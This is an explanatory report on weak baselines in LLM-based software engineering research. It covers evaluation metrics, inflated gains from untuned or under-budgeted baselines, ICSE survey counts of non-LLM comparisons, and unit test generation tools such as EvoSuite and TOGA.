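# Do LLM papers in software engineering compare against strong non-LLM baselines?

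## What a baseline is, and how a weak one inflates a gain

Some software engineering research produces tools that do part of a programmer's work, such as writing tests, finding security flaws, repairing bugs or estimating how long a job will take. Since the early 2020s, researchers have built many of these tools around large language models (LLMs), which are transformer neural networks that learn from huge quantities of text and code before they are given a particular task. A paper that introduces such a tool usually includes a table showing that the tool scores higher than a baseline, which is another method run on the same problems to show how much the new technique adds. The set of problems is the benchmark, and the improvement over the baseline is the reported gain.

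A reported gain therefore depends on two scores, and the authors have typically spent months raising only one of them. Someone deciding whether to use an LLM for a job wants to know how it compares with the best available tool. If the authors compared it with a worse one, the published gain usually overstates the LLM's advantage over the best tool.

### Four kinds of baseline

A trivial baseline is a very simple rule, such as predicting that every programming task will take the team's average time. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (Ellington, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a trivial predictor as one that returns a constant or applies a fixed rule with nothing fitted to the data, and uses its score as the minimum that any real model should reach.

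Traditional tools are programs designed by hand for a specific task. A static analyser, for example, checks code without running it and warns the programmer about a variable that may be empty when it is used. A search-based tool generates candidates (such as tests), scores them, and varies the best to get better ones, often with an evolutionary algorithm.

A small specialised model is a classifier or regressor trained for one task, with far fewer parameters than a general-purpose LLM. For example, a company might train one on its old bug reports to send each new report to the right team. Trivial rules, traditional tools and small specialised models are all non-LLM baselines.

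The plain prompt baseline does use an LLM, but with no engineered pipeline around it. For example, a programmer pastes a broken function into a chatbot and asks for a fix, perhaps several times. Comparing a technique with this baseline shows whether its pipeline adds anything to what the LLM can already do. *What Survives the Next Model?* (2026) makes this comparison for published techniques.

Any of these can be strong, because strength has little to do with complexity. A strong baseline is the best available alternative for the task, correctly configured, tuned with about as much effort as the new method, and given a comparable budget of time, money, computation or attempts. Ellington and colleagues took 36 prediction tasks from articles on deep learning (neural networks with many layers) in *Nature*, *Science* and Cell-family journals. They had an LLM, Claude Opus 5, write a single script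 for each task, with a 30-minute limit, no graphics processor and no pre-trained models. The median script closed 95.5% of the gap between the trivial predictor's score and the published deep-learning score, and on 12 of the 36 tasks the script matched or beat the published score. More than half of the scripts used gradient-boosted trees, a standard technique that adds up many small decision trees. The tasks came from the physical and life sciences rather than software engineering, and in most cases the documentation given to the LLM included the published score as a target, though it never included the test answers.

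The same authors distinguish three comparisons that a new method needs. An ablation removes one component to see whether it helps. A simple-baseline comparison checks whether a simpler kind of model does as well, and a state-of-the-art comparison tests the method against existing models of similar complexity. Ablations are easy to run because researchers already have all the parts, but they only compare a tool with a reduced version of itself, so they cannot show that the tool was needed.

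### What the scores measure

Suppose a program has 100 functions, 10 of them vulnerable to attack, and a detector flags 20 functions, 8 of which are vulnerable. Precision is the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable, here 8 of 20, or 0.40. Recall is the share of vulnerable functions that the detector flags, here 8 of 10, or 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.53 here. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a tool that flags every function gets perfect recall but a poor F1. Accuracy is the share of all functions that the detector labels correctly, here 86 of 100.

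Accuracy, precision, recall and F1 are the usual metrics in the field. In *A Systematic Literature Review on the Use of Deep Learning*, Watson, Cooper and colleagues (2021) reviewed 128 papers on deep learning in software engineering and found accuracy in about 46% of them, precision in 35%, recall in 33% and F1 in 26%.

Test suites need other measures, such as code coverage and the mutation score. Code coverage is the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests execute. To compute the mutation score, a tool creates mutants, which are copies of the program with small faults added. *Run, Forest, Run?* (Liem and Panichella, 2020) explains that a test kills a mutant if it passes on the original program and fails on the altered copy. The score is the number of killed mutants divided by the number of mutants that behave differently from the original. It shows whether the tests would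 detect faulty code, while coverage shows only that they ran the code. For example, a test that calls a function and checks nothing adds to coverage but kills almost no mutants.

### Splitting a reported gain

Call the three scores *new*, *weak* and *strong*. Multiplying and dividing by *strong* gives an identity:

new / weak = (new / strong) × (strong / weak)

The ratio on the left is the one the paper reports. The ratio new/strong is the gain over the best alternative, which is the figure a prospective user cares about. The ratio strong/weak is the improvement anyone could have had without the new tool, by replacing one old method with a better old one.

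In an invented example, a new tool scores 60, a weak baseline 40 and a strong baseline 57. A paper that compares the tool only with the weak baseline reports a gain of 50% (60/40 = 1.5). Against the strong baseline, the gain is about 5% (60/57 ≈ 1.05). The strong baseline, an older method, already beats the weak one by 42.5% (57/40 = 1.425), so 17 points of the reported 20-point gain come from the choice of baseline and 3 from the new tool.

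Fu and Menzies (2017) give a real example in *Easy over Hard*. An earlier team had trained a deep neural network to sort pairs of Stack Overflow questions into four classes, from duplicates to unrelated, and had compared it with a support vector machine (SVM), a classical classifier that looks for the widest margin between classes. Fu and Menzies tuned four settings of the same SVM with differential evolution, a search method that combines candidate settings into new ones and keeps whichever score higher.

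| | New | Weak | Strong | New / weak | New / strong | Strong / weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 60 | 40 | 57 | 1.50 | 1.05 | 1.43 |
| Fu and Menzies, overall F1 | 0.841 | 0.656 | 0.899 | 1.28 | 0.94 | 1.37 |

When Fu and Menzies tuned the SVM, the deep network's 28% gain over it became a 6% loss. The network also took 14 hours, compared with 10 minutes for the tuned SVM. They could not rerun the network because its code was not public, so they used its published scores and the original training and test data. Their own untuned SVM scored 0.650, close to the original 0.656, so a difference in set-up probably doesn't explain the reversal.

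Ratios need some care. The invented results, told as errors, are 40, 60 and 43 out of 100, so the new tool cuts errors by a third against the weak baseline and by 7% against the strong one: same data, different headline. Ratios also ignore what a trivial rule would achieve. Ellington and colleagues deal with this by subtracting the trivial score first and computing

(baseline − trivial) / (new − trivial)

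If a trivial rule scores 20 on the invented benchmark, the weak baseline achieves 50% of the new tool's gain over that rule, and the strong baseline achieves 92.5%.

The identity corrects only the denominator. If something has inflated *new*, a strong baseline does not remove that inflation.

### How a baseline becomes weak

Papers often omit a better method from the comparison. The best count comes from physics. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed articles that use machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow and related problems. Of 76 articles that claimed to outperform a standard numerical method, 60 used a weak baseline. McGreivy and Hakim then reproduced ten of the results with stronger baselines, and the standard method performed better in seven. One neural solver with a reported two- to threefold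 speed-up was about a thousand times slower than a different textbook method. Three of the 76 articles included a stronger comparison in the results section or appendix but gave the weaker one in the abstract.

A paper can also use the right method with the wrong settings, as happened with the SVM. Liem and Panichella surveyed 45 papers that use machine learning to predict software defects, poorly designed code or the results of mutation testing. Eleven mentioned default parameters and 29 did not report parameter values. When Liem and Panichella ran nominally the same algorithm in three popular software libraries, they got different scores, so knowing that a paper compared against a random forest isn't enough to judge how strong the baseline was. In work on graphics processors, a single numerical-precision setting can also affect the strength of a baseline.

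Unequal budgets can also inflate a gain. McGreivy and Hakim require a comparison at equal accuracy or equal runtime, because a numerical solver can trade one for the other. Without that rule, a solver on a coarse grid would seem much faster than the same solver on a fine grid. For LLM tools, the overlooked part of the budget is often the number of attempts. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested coding agents on 500 real GitHub issues. These agents are LLMs that work in a loop with tools such as a file editor and a test runner. One agent solved 34.4% of the issues with a single attempt at each, and 52.9% when it had five attempts and any one success counted. If this agent were both the new tool and the baseline, giving the new tool five attempts and the baseline one would show a 54% relative gain.

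Choosing a benchmark's problems by whether the baseline can solve them can decide the result in advance. Suppose two tools each solve half of 100 problems, independently of each other. If the benchmark keeps only the 50 problems the old tool failed, the new tool solves about 25 of them and the old tool solves none. The scores are accurate, but the new tool looks much better even though the two solved equally many of the original problems. A benchmark of loop invariants, which are used to prove programs correct, raises this problem.

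The choice of metric can also favour either the LLM or the baseline. In the example with 100 functions, a trivial rule that calls every function safe gets 90% accuracy and the detector gets 86%, even though the rule finds no vulnerabilities and the detector finds eight. Ranking them by F1 would put the detector first. Similarly, a search-based test generator that works by maximising coverage has an advantage when coverage is the metric, while an LLM has an advantage when outputs are scored on similarity to human-written text, because it learned from such text.

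Contamination, where the benchmark problems or their answers were in the LLM's training data, also inflates a gain. It raises the LLM's score and leaves the baseline's unchanged, so using a stronger baseline does not correct for it. Many benchmarks consist of bugs from public repositories, where the fixes have been available for years. An LLM may reproduce a fix from its training data, while a search-based tool that learned from no such data has to find one. Ellington and colleagues excluded pre-trained models from their automatic baselines because the public data used to train those models might have included the test cases.

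### The best of ten equal variants

Luck can also inflate a gain. The results of LLM tools vary between runs, and researchers commonly try several prompts or pipeline designs before settling on one.

Suppose a team builds ten variants, all exactly as good as the baseline. Each would average 50% over many runs, and single-run scores are normally distributed around that mean with a standard deviation of 2 points. The team runs each variant once and reports the best. The expected maximum of ten independent draws is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best variant scores about 53.1% on average. If the baseline was also run once, all eleven scores are equally likely to be the highest, so the best variant beats the baseline with probability 10/11. On average the paper reports a gain of about three points, or 6% in relative terms, even though no variant is better than the baseline. The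 expected gain grows slowly with the number of variants, from 0.85 standard deviations for three to 1.87 for twenty and about 2.5 for a hundred.

A standard deviation of 2 points is only a little larger than what Bjarnason and colleagues measured when they ran each of their agents ten times under identical conditions. One agent averaged 23.9% with a standard deviation of 1.4 points; its worst run scored 21.4% and its best 26.4%. That best run is 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, slightly higher than the formula predicts, and reporting it alone would show a 10% relative improvement over the agent's own average. Across all configurations, the gap between the best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory removes the randomness from an LLM's choice of words, did not eliminate the variation.

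Running each tool three times may not be enough to show which is better. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) tested six pairings of coding agent and LLM, 52 times each, on improving a small model that predicts flight delays. For the median pairing, the standard deviation between identical runs was larger than the gap between the highest and lowest of the six averages. Comparisons based on three runs of each pairing put the weaker one ahead 28 to 44% of the time. Telling the agents apart reliably would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. This was a single task with small true differences, and a tool that really doubles the baseline's score doesn't need that many runs, but many published gains are only a few points.

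The remedy is to choose the winner on one set of results and score it on another. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka did this with groups of three attempts, picking the best rule-abiding model on one set of flights and scoring it on a million flights that the agents had never seen. The chosen models still scored better than a typical single attempt, so the first scores had reflected real differences in quality as well as luck. When the variants are equally good, the winner's advantage disappears on the second set.

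Few older papers checked whether their results could be due to chance. Only 4 of the 45 papers that Liem and Panichella surveyed repeated their experiments with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. Watson and colleagues found statistical tests in about 5% of the papers they surveyed.

### Why careful authors choose weak baselines

Much of the reason papers use weak baselines is that old research tools do not run. Fu and Menzies complained in 2017 that most of the baselines in deep-learning papers on software engineering were either unavailable or too complicated to rebuild. Watson and colleagues found that researchers wrote their own versions of other people's methods for lack of public code, and judged that only about 14% of the 128 papers they examined had an online repository complete enough to replicate the work. A reimplementation written only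 for a comparison table will rarely be as good as the original. Availability seems to have improved since then. *What Survives the Next Model?* counts 133 papers with an LLM-based technique at the 2026 International Conference on Software Engineering, 105 of which had public artifacts. Those artifacts make it easier to compare against recent papers, but not against older tools, such as a test generator from 2012 that needs an obsolete version of Java.

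Tuning takes effort, and authors naturally spend it on their own method. Fu and Menzies cite a survey in which only 4 of 57 software engineering papers that used a popular topic model explored tuning it. Choosing a strong baseline also takes expertise. McGreivy and Hakim note that even people with years of experience in numerical methods struggle to predict which one will be fastest on a given problem, and a newcomer from machine learning has even less chance. An LLM researcher presumably has the same difficulty choosing among methods from twenty years of search-based testing. The effort required is becoming a weaker excuse, though, now that an LLM can write and run a respectable baseline in half an hour, as one did for Ellington and colleagues.

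Reviewers also like new ideas and positive results. McGreivy and Hakim argue that a paper with a weak baseline is, other things being equal, more likely to get into a prestigious venue. They do not measure this directly, but their counts are consistent with it. In a sample of 232 articles whose abstracts mentioned experimental results, 220 mentioned only positive ones and none mentioned only negative ones. Articles with strong baselines also tended to report smaller improvements. Even if every team chose its baseline without bias, a venue that prefers large gains would accumulate papers with weak baselines, because many of the large gains come from those papers.

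### The complaint before LLMs

Software engineering researchers had this argument about deep learning well before LLMs arrived. *Are Deep Neural Networks the Best Choice for Modeling Source Code?* (Hellendoorn and Devanbu, 2017) reported that n-gram models carefully adapted to source code could surpass recurrent neural networks at predicting code. An n-gram model predicts the next word by counting what followed the same few words before. A year later, *500+ Times Faster Than Deep Learning* (Majumder, Balaji and colleagues, 2018) returned to the Stack Overflow task on which Fu and Menzies had tested their tuned SVM. The method split the data into clusters and tuned a simple learner within each. It took less than a five-hundredth of the deep network's training time and came within 2% of its F1.

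Critics of neural models can also choose a weak baseline. In 2018, a nearest-neighbour method for writing commit messages, the short notes that describe a change to a program, scored 38.55 on BLEU, a 0 to 100 measure of overlap with the human-written message. The method copied the message of the most similar earlier change. A neural translation model scored 31.92, but *A Sketch-Based Neural Model for Generating Commit Messages from Diffs* (Pavel and Rebedea, 2021) showed that this model was shallow. A deeper version with standard refinements scored about 38.4, effectively a tie, although the copying method kept a small lead on a cleaned version of the data.

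The n-gram result did not last long either. Adapting the n-gram model to code had raised its score on Java from 58% to 77%, on a measure of how high the right word comes in a list of suggestions. In *Big Code != Big Vocabulary* (2020), a neural model that assembles unfamiliar names from smaller pieces beat even the adapted version, and did so again on a larger data set. This is much stronger evidence for the neural model than beating the 58% model would have been.

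By 2021, papers often compared their method with something simpler, but not always. About 16% of those that Watson and colleagues reviewed neither tried a simpler method nor varied the complexity of their own. *Empirical and Sustainability Aspects of Software Engineering Research* (2025) reports that, among LLM papers since then, the number with a non-LLM baseline has risen but the share has fallen.

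## How often papers make the comparison

That finding comes from papers at the International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE), the field's leading conference. For *Empirical and Sustainability Aspects of Software Engineering Research*, six researchers screened all 692 papers in its research track from 2023 to 2025. They searched for terms such as "language model", "chatbot" and "BERT" (an early transformer model), which left 304 candidates. They then read the titles, abstracts and full texts in turn, narrowing these to 174 LLM papers. To see what the search had missed, they also checked 80 of the other 388 papers and found three more, for a total of 177. If the unchecked papers resemble the checked ones, about a dozen LLM papers are still missing, too few to change the result much.

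A paper qualified if it described an experiment with at least one LLM, whether as the main method or only as a comparison. The researchers then checked whether the paper reported running at least one non-LLM technique on the same task.

| ICSE research track | LLM papers | With a non-LLM baseline | Without one | Share with one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 32 | 27 | 5 | 84.4% |
| 2024 | 55 | 36 | 19 | 65.5% |
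| 2025 | 90 | 51 | 39 | 56.7% |
| All three years | 177 | 114 | 63 | 64.4% |

The share of LLM papers with a non-LLM baseline fell because the number of LLM papers nearly tripled, while the number with such a baseline nearly doubled. The number without one rose from 5 to 39. A drop in share as large as the one from 2023 to 2025 would be unlikely to arise by chance, but the change from 2024 to 2025 could be noise.

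The models used in these papers changed over the same period. CodeBERT, a small transformer trained on code, was the most popular model in 2023, when 11 of the 32 papers used it. By 2025 only 12 of 90 did, while half used GPT-4. This may explain part of the fall, because a researcher who trains CodeBERT to classify code has many earlier classifiers to compare it against, while one who prompts GPT-4 can easily fill a results table with other LLMs.

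The series stops at 2025. Williams, Kyrkos and colleagues (2026), in *Early Reflections on How Large Language Models are Reshaping Software Engineering Research*, extended the collection to 488 LLM papers from ICSE 2019 to 2026, but they counted countries, institutions and types of model, not baselines. LLMs have certainly become more common since. Of the 236 papers at ICSE 2026 that introduced an automated technique, 133 used one, according to *What Survives the Next Model?*

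### The 5% claim

Some critics of LLM research give a far lower figure. *From Brittle to Robust* (Senthilkumar and Menzies, 2026) says that a systematic review of 229 papers found only 13 (5.7%) that compared LLMs with other approaches. Tim Menzies, who also co-wrote *Easy over Hard*, makes the same claim in *The Case for Compact AI*, an opinion piece in Communications of the ACM that calls the lack of comparisons a major methodological mistake. The piece gives the share as 5% and credits it to a review by Xinyi Hou and colleagues.

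The first version of *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (Hou, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) did cover 229 papers, but its discussion of baselines does not support the claim. The review describes the use of baselines as common practice and counts how many papers use each metric, not how many compare an LLM with something else.

Elsewhere in the review, two tables list the baselines in eight papers, four on generating code and four on repairing it. Seven used only other language models as baselines. The eighth also included older repair tools such as TBar, which fixes bugs with hand-written templates. The eight papers illustrate the best results on these two tasks and are not a sample of the 229.

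The text of the review also mentions several comparisons with non-LLM methods. In one, BERT beat traditional methods at classifying software requirements. In another, the transformer T5 beat an n-gram model at completing code comments, though the n-gram model remained competitive. Counting remarks like these could perhaps give 13, but Hou and colleagues give most papers only a sentence or two, so the count would miss any comparison they didn't mention.

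The figure does not match the later version of the review either. The opinion piece cites the 2024 journal version, which covers 395 papers published up to January 2024. Five per cent of those would be about 20 papers, not 13. A reproducibility study with the same main title as the review, *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025), reused all but one of the 395 papers, which had been retracted.

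The 5% figure may also be too low. The ICSE survey found 27 LLM papers with a non-LLM baseline at ICSE 2023 alone. Hou and colleagues searched ICSE by hand and stopped collecting papers for the first version on August 1, 2023, after that year's conference, so their 229 papers could include some of those 27. If they include at least 14, the total of 13 is too low by the ICSE survey's definition. It is unclear how many they include, but it would be unwise to rely on the 5% figure without a list of the 13 papers.

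### Why the two counts differ

Even if both counts were accurate, they would measure different things. The most important difference is probably what counts as a comparison. The ICSE survey accepts any technique without an LLM, which presumably includes other neural networks as well as traditional tools. It also includes papers in which the LLM is only a baseline, so a paper comparing a new static analyser with ChatGPT would qualify almost automatically. Menzies's phrase "considered alternatives" could mean something narrower, such as trying a simpler and cheaper method, but neither publication defines it.

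The share of papers that make the comparison also depends on which papers are counted. ICSE is highly selective, and its reviewers may ask for missing baselines. Hou and colleagues drew on seven databases and included preprints from 2022 and 2023 that no journal or conference had yet accepted. About 62% of the papers they collected were about generating something, and code generation was the most common task, with 45 papers. Few traditional tools can turn an English description into a Python function, so the share should be lower in a broad collection with many code generation papers than at ICSE.

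Both groups include small transformers such as BERT and T5, so the definition of an LLM explains less of the difference between them than one might expect. A stricter definition would probably lower the ICSE figure, because it would exclude many of the papers that compare their models with older classifiers.

The difference in years makes the gap harder to explain. Hou and colleagues' first version covers papers from 2017 to mid-2023, and the share at ICSE was highest in 2023. If other venues followed the same trend, the earlier papers should have had more non-LLM baselines. The share across the whole literature could well be lower than at ICSE, but these differences don't make 5% look likely.

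### A counted baseline can still be weak

The ICSE survey records whether a paper includes at least one non-LLM baseline, not how strong that baseline is. A paper that compared its LLM with a ten-year-old tool on default settings would count the same as one that tuned the three best tools available. The deep-learning paper that Fu and Menzies re-tested would have passed a similar check for non-neural baselines, even though its SVM baseline turned out to be weak.

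So 57% is closer to an upper limit than an estimate of the share of 2025 papers with a strong non-LLM baseline, and the true share could be much lower. If the 51 ICSE papers from 2025 had weak baselines as often as the physics papers that McGreivy and Hakim reviewed (60 of 76), only about 11 of the 90 LLM papers that year would have a strong one. There is no particular reason to think the two fields have the same rate, and nobody seems to have checked the baselines in those 51 papers.

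Readers often can't check whether the methods had the same budget, because many papers don't report how much time or money their own method took. Only 18 of the 177 ICSE papers gave any cost in money, and 68 mentioned time, sometimes only for a single call to the LLM. Thirty-six described both the time and the hardware, which a reader would need to estimate the energy used.

### Better than guessing?

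More detailed evidence comes from research on defect prediction, in which a model uses facts about code, such as its length, to predict which parts contain bugs. In *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction*, Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues (2026) took a random sample of 101 papers from 2019 to 2023, out of an estimated 1,585 on the subject, and checked each for nine problems. They flagged 43 of the 101 for lacking any benchmark to show that the model did better than guessing, which is about the weakest test a baseline can provide.

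Part of the trouble is that F1, the most popular metric, has no fixed value for guessing. Of the 97 papers that sorted code into two classes, 61 used it. If 10 of 100 functions are faulty, a trivial rule that flags every function has a precision of 0.10 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.18. If 50 are faulty, its F1 is 0.67. A model with an F1 of 0.60 would easily beat the rule on the first set and lose to it on the second, so the score means little unless the paper also gives the score of a trivial baseline.

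Other metrics have a fixed value for guessing. One is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen faulty function a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing gives 0.5. Another is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), for which guessing gives 0 and perfect prediction gives 1:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

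Here TP is the number of faulty functions the model flags, FP the number of sound ones it flags, TN the number of sound ones it passes, and FN the number of faulty ones it misses. For the vulnerability detector in the earlier example, these are 8, 12, 78 and 2. Its MCC is (624 − 24) / 1,200, or 0.5, well above the 0 expected from guessing.

Of the 97 papers, 58 used AUC, MCC or a similar metric, so a reader could at least compare the result with chance. Destefanis and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 16 of 33 defect prediction papers contained at least one result worse than chance.

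The same study found that 18 of the 46 papers with statistical tests did not correct for running multiple tests. The typical paper with tests ran 24. At the usual 5% threshold, 24 independent comparisons between equally good models would produce at least one "significant" difference about 71% of the time. Only 19 of the 101 papers linked to their analysis code. The number of problems per paper did not fall over the five years studied.

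The audit covers machine learning in general, so it doesn't give a rate for LLM papers. But defect prediction is an old task with well-known data sets and plenty of simple baselines. If papers on it often leave out the comparison with guessing, it would be optimistic to assume that papers on newer tasks choose their baselines carefully.

### Who tunes the baseline?

*Investigating Reproducibility in Deep Learning-Based Software Fault Prediction* (Mukhtar, Jannach and Wotawa, 2024) examined how much papers report about their baselines. It reviewed 56 papers from leading software engineering conferences between 2019 and 2022 that used deep learning to predict or locate faults. Many used transformers, including BERT, so some would count as LLM papers under the ICSE survey's definition.

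Forty-one of the 56 papers (73%) discussed how they tuned the new model. For the baselines, 78% gave no information about tuning, and 94% did not give the range of settings tried. Only four papers reported the best settings for the new model, and none reported them for the baselines. Of the 36 papers with a working code repository, 35 included the new model, but 75% left out the baselines.

Researchers may tune their models without mentioning it in the paper. But tuning several deep-learning models on several data sets can take days or weeks, and Mukhtar and colleagues find it surprising that authors would do so much work and not mention it. They suggest that some authors put a lot of effort into tuning their own model and much less into tuning the models they compare it with. They also point to signs in other research that authors sometimes copy a baseline's score from an older paper instead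 of running the baseline themselves. This is risky because the older study may have split the data or calculated the metric differently.

Copying published results is sometimes the only option, as it was for Fu and Menzies, but they checked that their set-up matched the original. Without such a check, a reader can't tell how much of a difference in results comes from the method and how much from the set-up.

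### What the 2025 guidelines ask for

*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2025) offers eight guidelines that separate what researchers must do from what they should do. The project began with a discussion at a 2024 meeting of software engineering researchers, and outside experts reviewed the result.

Two of the eight concern baselines. One recommends using an open LLM, which other researchers can download and run, as a baseline. The other calls for suitable baselines, benchmarks and metrics.

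An open LLM mainly helps with reproducibility, because a company can change or withdraw a commercial model, and then nobody can repeat the experiment exactly. But comparing GPT-4 with an open LLM doesn't show whether the task needs an LLM. The guideline on suitable baselines addresses that question, though much depends on how researchers and reviewers interpret "suitable". For finding bugs in C code, a set of baselines without a good static analyser would be hard to defend. The group wrote mainly for researchers planning a study, although reviewers are best placed to ask for a missing baseline.

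*Empirical and Sustainability Aspects of Software Engineering Research* recommends prioritizing comparisons with non-LLM techniques, so that researchers and companies do not adopt an expensive technology where a cheaper one would do. For papers on code classification, Destefanis and colleagues also ask researchers to use at least one metric on which guessing always gets the same score, and to publish the full counts of right and wrong predictions so that anyone can calculate other metrics.

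### Objections to requiring a non-LLM baseline

Adding a traditional baseline to an LLM study often costs little, because many traditional methods need little computation. In *Better Together, in the Right Order* (2026), an optimiser with no LLM ran about a thousand times faster than an LLM-based method and scored only slightly lower. Installing, learning and tuning the tool usually takes more resources than running it, which is a reason to require one well-tuned baseline instead of five on default settings. Cost is a stronger objection when the best alternative is itself a large neural network, because LLM experiments are already expensive. Among 57 ICSE paper authors who answered a questionnaire, spending on commercial models over the past year ranged from $200 to $50,000, and 56% did not know whether they could keep paying. A paper could reasonably use fewer data sets when comparing against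 a large neural network.

Many old tools also no longer run. Mukhtar and colleagues cite a study of 601 code repositories published with scientific articles, in which only 32.1% of the experiments ran successfully. The same problem affects comparisons between LLM tools. At ICSE from 2023 to 2025, 18.6% of LLM papers earned a badge for making their materials available, compared with 41.4% of other papers. Of the 105 LLM papers from ICSE 2026 with public materials, *What Survives the Next Model?* had to drop 39, for reasons such as incomplete data or a need for specialised software. It would be unfair to reject a paper because somebody else's old software doesn't compile. If the best traditional tool is unusable, authors can try the next best one, or use the old tool's published scores on the same data and disclose this.

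Some tasks have no traditional tool to compare an LLM against, which is the most serious objection to expecting a comparison. For example, no search-based program from 2015 could turn a paragraph of English into a working web page. But such tasks are probably a minority. Saghi, Sabouri and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Are We Just Applying LLMs?*, classified 1,318 papers on artificial intelligence from three leading conferences between 2023 and 2026. They judged that 92.6% dealt with problems the field was already studying between 2018 and 2022, and only 90 dealt with new ones. Nearly all the new problems came from building, using or governing LLMs themselves.

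Those numbers need some caution because Saghi and colleagues used an LLM to sort the papers from their titles and abstracts, and the human check did not cover this question. A problem can also be old without having a good traditional solution. Even so, researchers usually have something to compare with. Even for a text-writing task like commit messages, copying the message from the most similar earlier change turned out to be a strong method. Where copying makes no sense, researchers can still compare their pipeline with a plain prompt.

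Researchers have to run the older methods to know whether an LLM beats them, though some may feel this is a waste of time because they expect the LLM to win. Sometimes it does win. Senthilkumar and Menzies first found that LLMs did worse than standard optimisers on software tuning problems with many settings. In *From Brittle to Robust*, they prompted the LLM differently and beat the standard optimisers across a set of 49 tasks.

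## Unit test generation compared with search-based tools

A unit test runs one small part of a program, such as a function or a class, and checks the result. Tools that write unit tests automatically existed long before LLMs. The best known for Java is EvoSuite, a search-based tool that has won several of the regular competitions between test generators. It is free and still works on many projects, so researchers studying LLM-written Java tests can easily use it as a strong baseline. Several papers report beating EvoSuite, but the result often depends on whether the researchers measured coverage, mutation score or real bugs found.

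### The two parts of a test

A unit test has a prefix, which sets up the inputs and calls the code, and an oracle, which states the expected result. Chu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation*, use the example of a function that returns the larger of two numbers. The prefix might call it with 3 and 5, and the oracle would check that the answer is 5.

EvoSuite evolves its prefixes from random sequences of calls. It runs each sequence and scores it by how close it came to a branch of the program that no test has reached. For example, if a branch runs only when a variable equals 100, a test that sets the variable to 90 scores better than one that sets it to 40. The test with 90 is therefore more likely to survive into the next generation, where EvoSuite alters it or combines it with another test. Recent studies usually run EvoSuite with the DynaMOSA algorithm,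 which treats each branch as a separate goal.

This search has trouble when a near miss scores no better than a complete miss. For example, a variable either holds an object or is empty, so EvoSuite can't measure how close a test came to satisfying a check for emptiness. A branch that needs a valid IP address can also take many attempts to reach.

EvoSuite produces the oracle by running the finished test and recording whatever the code returns. Researchers call this a regression oracle because it catches later changes in behaviour. The recorded result is the right one to expect only if the code is already correct. *TOGA* (Dinella, Ryan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a faulty stack, a pile of items with a "pop" function that should remove the top one but does nothing. A test adds one item, pops it and checks whether the stack is empty. It should be, but the item is still there,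 so EvoSuite writes a test that requires the stack not to be empty, which passes now and would fail if anyone fixed the bug.

An LLM writes both parts from a prompt. In *Test Wars*, Abdullin, Derakhshanfar and Panichella (2025) evaluated TestSpark, an LLM tool whose default prompt contains the class's source code and a request for tests that reach 100% line coverage. An LLM can usually produce a valid IP address on the first attempt, and it can infer from the name "pop" that the stack should end up empty. But it can also write tests that call functions that do not exist or check for the wrong answer. Many LLM tools therefore compile and run the tests, then send any error messages back to the LLM for another try.

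Coverage depends mainly on a test's prefix, while killing a mutant also requires a strict oracle. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (Wang, Xu et al., 2025) reports a set of LLM-written tests with 100% coverage and a mutation score of only 4%. It also describes a date-checking function with a mutant that wrongly rejects April 1. The LLM tended to test day 0 and days well inside the month, but only a test that uses April 1 can kill this mutant.

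Finding a bug that is already in the code is even harder, because the oracle has to specify what the code should do. A regression oracle cannot do that, although the test prefix may still expose the bug by crashing the program.

### TOGA and the "no exception" rule

Dinella and colleagues built TOGA to supply the missing oracles. It takes prefixes from EvoSuite and uses two copies of CodeBERT, so it is an LLM tool only if the term includes small transformers. One copy predicts whether the prefix should raise an exception, Java's signal that something has gone wrong. If it predicts no exception, TOGA generates possible assertions from templates, and the other copy picks the most likely one. When its confidence is low, TOGA adds no assertion.

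TOGA was evaluated on Defects4J, a collection of 835 real bugs from 17 Java projects, with a faulty and a repaired version of the program for each bug. A test finds a bug if it fails on the faulty version and passes on the repaired one. TOGA found 57 bugs, including 30 that no other method in the comparison found. Randoop, a random test generator, was second with 20. A neural model that writes assertions from scratch found 6, and JDoctor, which derives oracles from code comments, found 1.

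A year later, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Realistic Evaluation for Neural Test Oracle Generation*, noticed that most of the 57 bugs made the program raise an exception. A tool can catch those without predicting anything, because a Java test fails by default if an exception interrupts it. So they added a trivial baseline, NoException, which runs EvoSuite's prefixes without assertions and reports every exception as a bug. They also generated the prefixes from the faulty versions, since a programmer hunting for a bug does not yet have the repaired program. They averaged the results over ten runs.

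| | Bugs found | Tests that exposed a bug | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoException | 44.4 | 73.5 | 9,416 | 0.77% |
| TOGA | 64.4 | 110.7 | 29,099 | 0.38% |

The rule found 68.9% as many bugs as TOGA at twice the precision. On average, it found 4.7 bugs that TOGA missed. A programmer would have to read about 130 failing tests from the rule, or more than 260 from TOGA, to reach one that exposed a bug. TOGA's 20 extra bugs came with almost 20,000 extra false alarms.

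The original metric made this hard to see. Dinella and colleagues reported a false positive rate, which is the share of failures among tests that give the same result on both versions of the program. TOGA's rate in the re-evaluation looks tolerable at 22.1% because the denominator includes roughly 100,000 tests that passed on both versions, which a programmer would never look at.

The program version also mattered. TOGA found 104.2 bugs instead of 64.4 when Liu and colleagues generated the prefixes from the repaired programs, as the original study had done. EvoSuite tries to cover every branch, including any that the repair added, so its prefixes can contain information about a fix that wouldn't exist yet when testing for unknown bugs.

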